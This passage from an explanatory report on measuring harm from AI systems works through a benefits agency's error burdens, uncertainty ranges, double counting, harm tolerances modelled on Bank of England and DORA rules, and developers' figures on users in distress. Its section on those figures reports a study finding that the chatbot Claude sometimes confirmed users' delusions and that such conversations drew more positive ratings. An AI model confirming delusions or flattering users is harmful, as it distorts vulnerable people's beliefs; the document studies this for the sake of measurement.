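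None of these studies measured harm to people who depend on an organisation that uses AI, but the benefits agency could estimate it for one of its own outages. System B decides 100,000 claims a year, or about 400 per working day. If an outage delayed 400 payments by one day, the burden would be at most 400 × 1/365 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1 weighted person-years, compared with 155 from a year of B's wrongful decisions. The harm would be greater if the same outage also stopped the office that makes emergency payments, because claimants would have no fallback while their payments were delayed.

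## Reporting the result and deciding when to act

The benefits agency could announce that system B causes 155 weighted person-years of harm a year and leave it at that. Readers couldn't tell from this number whether many people lost a little or a few lost their homes, or how much of it depends on uncertain weights. It is more useful to put several measures side by side, each with a range and the assumption that matters most:

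| Measure | System A | System B | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful cut-offs per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | Caseworkers rechecked every stopped payment |
| People affected | 1,000 | 1,000 | One error per person, families not counted |
| Worst-off group | None stands out (0.004 person-years each) | 200 people who lost their homes (170 to 230), 0.475 person-years each | The 100 hard-to-reach claimants the agency traced resemble the other 300 |
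| Duration | 2 weeks without income | 9 months without income, 2 years without a home | Averages only, range not measured |
| Burden in weighted person-years | 4 (0.8 to 12) | 155 (35 to 425) | Severity weights |
| Spread | None known | 5,000 wrong decisions in total (3,100 to 13,100) | Each wrong decision causes 0.8 more on average, and only chance makes some spread further |

The top two rows have no range because the agency counted everyone. If it had rechecked only a sample, they would need one. The duration row should have a range, since an average wait of nine months could include people who waited two weeks and people who waited two years. The upper limit for spread is the least reliable number in the table, because uneven spread could raise it to about 250,000.

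### Counting each harm once

The rows describe the same harm in different ways, so adding them up would double-count it. The 200 people who lost their homes are among the 1,000 claimants, and they account for 95 of the 155 person-years. The 5,000 wrong decisions include refusals by lenders and landlords that led to some of those evictions. Multiplying 5,000 by the average harm per error would count the evictions again.

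The same problem arises when several organisations report. If the agency, the fraud register and a landlords' association each publish an estimate, all three may include the same 200 homes, and a ministry that adds the estimates will count those homes as 600. The safest remedy is a shared list with one line per harm, recording the person affected, the kind of loss, and when it began and ended. Several organisations can be responsible for the same line, but the ministry counts it only once.

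Evaluators need to specify whose loss a financial total measures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how financial firms classify computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It includes compensation to customers among a firm's costs, which is correct for measuring the firm's loss. But if a customer loses €1,000 and the firm pays it back, an evaluator who adds the firm's cost to the customer's original loss will count the same €1,000 twice and get €2,000. The regulation excludes insurance premiums and upgrades made after the incident, which would otherwise inflate the total.

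### Which assumption could reverse the ranking

The 80 person-years from lost homes come from multiplying the number of people, the time they spend without a home and the severity weight. If each input could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the extremes are 10 and 640, but independent errors are seldom all in the same direction. An evaluator can estimate the likely range by having a computer draw each input at random from its range, multiply the three, and repeat this thousands of times. If the factor of two marks the 95% range of each input, the middle 95% of the results will run from about 24 to 266.

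This narrower range is justified only if the errors are independent. The people who are hardest to trace may also stay homeless longest, in which case the estimates of both the number of people and the duration would be too low.

When two systems share an input, each run of the simulation should use the same draw for both. System C makes ten times as many errors as B but corrects them in eight weeks. B's burden is 35 and C's is 30 with the lowest weights, rising to 425 and 450 with the highest. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but in both cases the systems are within about a sixth of each other. A change in one weight relative to the other could separate them.

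To find the assumption that could reverse a ranking, the evaluator changes one input until the two burdens are equal and then asks whether that value is plausible. System A would have to wrongly cut off almost 39,000 of its 100,000 claimants to do as much harm as B. Even if B had caused no evictions at all, its burden would be 75 compared with A's 4. For B and C, whose burdens are 155 and 150, small changes are enough:

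| Assumption | Value used | C is worse than B if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their homes because of B | 200 | 187 or fewer |
| Time they take to find another home | 24 months | less than 22.5 months |
| Time C takes to correct an error | 55 days | 57 days or more |
| Severity of a year without a home, relative to a year without income | 2 times | less than 1.875 times |

The agency's follow-up put the number of lost homes between about 170 and 230, so the agency can't tell which system has the larger burden and should report a tie. If it has to choose anyway, it could trace more of the missing claimants, or decide that B's harm being concentrated on 200 people matters more than a difference of five person-years. Changing two assumptions together is also worthwhile when the margin is this small, because testing them one at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking.

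### Acting on a rise in harm

A standing condition, such as distress among a chatbot's users, is always present, so the trigger for action has to be crossing a *tolerance*, a level or rate of harm set in advance. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. Three kinds of change would count as reportable events: a jump above the baseline, a sustained increase over a fixed period, or a particular category crossing a limit.

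Suppose a developer checks a random sample of a million users every week and normally finds 700 who show signs of distress. In a typical week, the count varies by about 26 through chance alone. An alarm set at 753 would go off by chance about once a year, while one set at 780 would do so less than once in ten years. The higher threshold misses small rises, but the developer can catch those by also looking for a run of high counts. The probability that any given eight weeks would all be above 700 by chance is about 1 in 256.

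Updating the baseline can hide a steady increase. If the developer updates it every year and sets the alarm at a 15% rise, a rate that grows by 10% a year will never trigger the alarm, even though the rate will more than double in eight years. The developer should therefore keep using the original baseline alongside any newer one.

A stable rate can also be intolerable. System B might cause 200 evictions every year without any abnormal rise, so the agency needs an absolute limit too. If that limit applies only to a rate, the number of people harmed can grow without exceeding the limit because more people use the system.

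### Two precedents from finance

The rules of financial regulation, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a model, only partly fit standing conditions. In *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to set an *impact tolerance*, the maximum tolerable disruption, for each important service. Firms must always express it as a length of time, if necessary with other measures such as the number of interrupted transactions. The limit is the point at which further disruption would endanger the firm, insurance policyholders or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability.

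A firm can find this point by imagining that the service is down for a day, judging the damage, and then imagining a longer outage. It has to assume that a disruption will happen, however likely it is. The Prudential Regulation Authority also tells firms to ignore how often disruptions occur, because the tolerance applies to a single one. A service that failed every week for slightly less than the limit would never breach its impact tolerance. For a standing condition, frequency is the main concern, so this part of the precedent doesn't apply.

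A time limit distinguishes A from B. If most claimants' savings run out after four weeks, the agency could decide that nobody should wait longer than that for a correction. A would stay within the limit, and B would exceed it by about eight months. Two other expectations also suit AI. Firms should consider whether related services could fail together and compound the effects on the same customers, and they have to stay within the tolerance even when a supplier provides part of the service.

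Under DORA, repeated incidents can together count as one major incident. The European Commission requires all but the smallest firms to check every month for incidents that have occurred at least twice in six months with the same apparent root cause, and to combine them. Suppose a bank's payment service, which counts as critical, fails three times in five months because of the same fault. Each failure lasts three hours and affects a different 4% of customers. An incident usually has to cross two of the regulation's thresholds to count as major, and each failure crosses only the one for downtime, which is two hours. Together, the failures affect 12% of customers, which is also above the 10% threshold for customers affected, so the bank has to treat them as one major incident.

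The regulation has no rule for counting customers affected by more than one of the failures. If the same 4% of customers suffered all three, a bank that counted people would get 4%, and one that counted effects would get 12%. AI rules modelled on DORA should specify which to count.

DORA also lacks a baseline. Its thresholds are fixed, and firms measure each incident's duration from when it occurs until they resolve it, which is impossible for a condition that never ends. Gomez and colleagues describe a closer precedent, in which banks compare fraud losses with their usual level. For AI harm, the agency or developer would have to combine that comparison with DORA's grouping of related events and the Bank of England's time limits.

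### Developers' figures on users in distress

Two sets of figures from AI developers could serve as starting points. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07% to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, but OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning is separate and about twice as high.

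Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, about 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. The three categories overlap, so adding their shares would count some users more than once. Between 0.15% and 0.37% of users fall into at least one category.

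Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion.

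| | OpenAI | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Weekly users, with separate figures for messages | Conversations |
| What the figure counts | Possible signs of distress in users | Potential for a conversation to harm users |
| Baseline | A single estimate | A single week, plus a trend from a different sample |

The two headline figures, 0.07% and 0.076%, are close but count different things. The second is a share of conversations. If every Claude user had 20 conversations a week and the severe cases were spread at random, about 1.5% of users would have at least one that week. If the cases were concentrated among as few people as possible, the share would be 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations to users, so an evaluator can't estimate how many people were affected.

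OpenAI's figure has a similar gap over time. If the same 560,000 people showed signs every week, the total for the year would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be 29 million. To estimate the burden, we need to know which is closer to the truth, because episodes would be long in the first case and short in the second.

OpenAI warns that its detector wrongly flags some users, which makes changes in the true rate harder to see. Suppose 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.046% of everyone else. The reported rate would be 0.07%. If the true rate doubled, the reported rate would rise only to 0.094%, about a third higher. OpenAI also expects to change its methods, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. It could keep them comparable by running the old and new detectors on the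 same conversations for a few weeks.

The rise that Sharma and colleagues report between late 2024 and late 2025 comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down, not from the larger sample of 1.5 million. Gomez and colleagues mention the rise alongside the figure from the larger sample, as if both came from the same conversations.

People's reasons for rating a conversation may have changed over the year. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 rated conversations are potentially harmful. If Claude improves and users send half as many ratings of ordinary conversations, the harmful share rises from 3% to 5.8% with no increase in harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems. The rise they observed also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift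 towards those topics can't account for all of it.

Newer figures exist for the number of users but apparently not for the share in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share with signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, that would be at least 630,000 people. A tolerance based only on the rate would miss this increase. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

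Some evidence now comes from outside the companies. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people having their first episode of psychosis. These patients may be a worst-off group, but if they also make up about 61% of all the centre's psychosis patients, they are at no greater risk than the others.

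### Asking experts when there are no data

For harms with no baseline or past event to learn from, the evaluator can fall back on expert judgement. In a *Delphi study*, experts give anonymous estimates and reasons, read what the others wrote, then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. The survey covered 24 types of AI risk. Experts rated only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

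For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% range of 16.9% to 26.4%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, it fell to about 12%.

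The range measures uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, not how likely they are to be right. The panelists were AI risk specialists, many of whom may have joined because they were worried. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some catastrophes twice. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

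The severity scale has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where a $50 billion loss would fall, because the researchers raised the top threshold after a pilot test. They acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

The study is therefore a reasonable guide to which harms to measure first, but a poor basis for setting a tolerance. Its method is more useful than its numbers, so the benefits agency could ask housing advisers how long evicted claimants take to find a home, and have them spread 100 points over several possible durations instead of giving a single answer. The agency should include a few questions whose answers it already knows, to check whether the advisers tend to be overconfident.

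### Objections to a combined score

Critics argue that combined scores hide value choices. Gomez and colleagues accept this about their own severity scale, which places deaths, distress and damage to democracy on the same five levels. They add that harms that are easy to quantify tend to get more attention. But an error count also contains a value choice, since it treats all errors as equally bad. The agency can publish its formula and let readers insert their own weights, which could change the choice between B and C. Some value choices would still be hidden, because readers can't weight a harm that the agency left out.

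Any measure that affects budgets or reputations also gives people a reason to game it. The agency could shorten the average wait by closing appeals before resolving them, and a developer could report fewer users in distress by making its detector less sensitive. User ratings are an especially bad substitute for measuring harm. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations and those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, so ratings can reveal harm that users have noticed.

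Publishing several measures makes them harder to game, particularly if an outsider rechecks a sample of cases. For example, closing appeals early would shorten the recorded wait but leave more wrongly stopped payments for the outsider to find. Outsiders usually lack the data to do this for chatbots. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers see most of the early signs of harm and have the least incentive to report them.

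The cost objection is strongest for small organisations. DORA makes some allowance for this in the financial rules by letting firms estimate the number of affected customers from comparable periods. The agency can also match its effort to the decision. It can reject B in favour of A without surveying severity weights, but distinguishing B from C would cost far more and might not be worth it when the two are nearly tied. Continuous monitoring of a chatbot is expensive at any scale, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost across them.

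A burden estimate may also arrive after the damage is done. Even direct review of conversations can be too slow. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with disturbing messages. The agency therefore shouldn't wait for the full calculation before acting. If corrections have a four-week limit, B would breach its tolerance in the fifth week after the first wrongful cut-off, while an eviction might take 15 months.

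The agency doesn't know a cut-off was wrongful until somebody has checked it. It could start timing when a claimant appeals, but that would include some people whose payments it was right to stop and miss everyone who never appeals. Rechecking a random sample of stopped payments every week would find some of the wrongly cut-off people who don't appeal, and the agency could restore their income before they fell behind on the rent.
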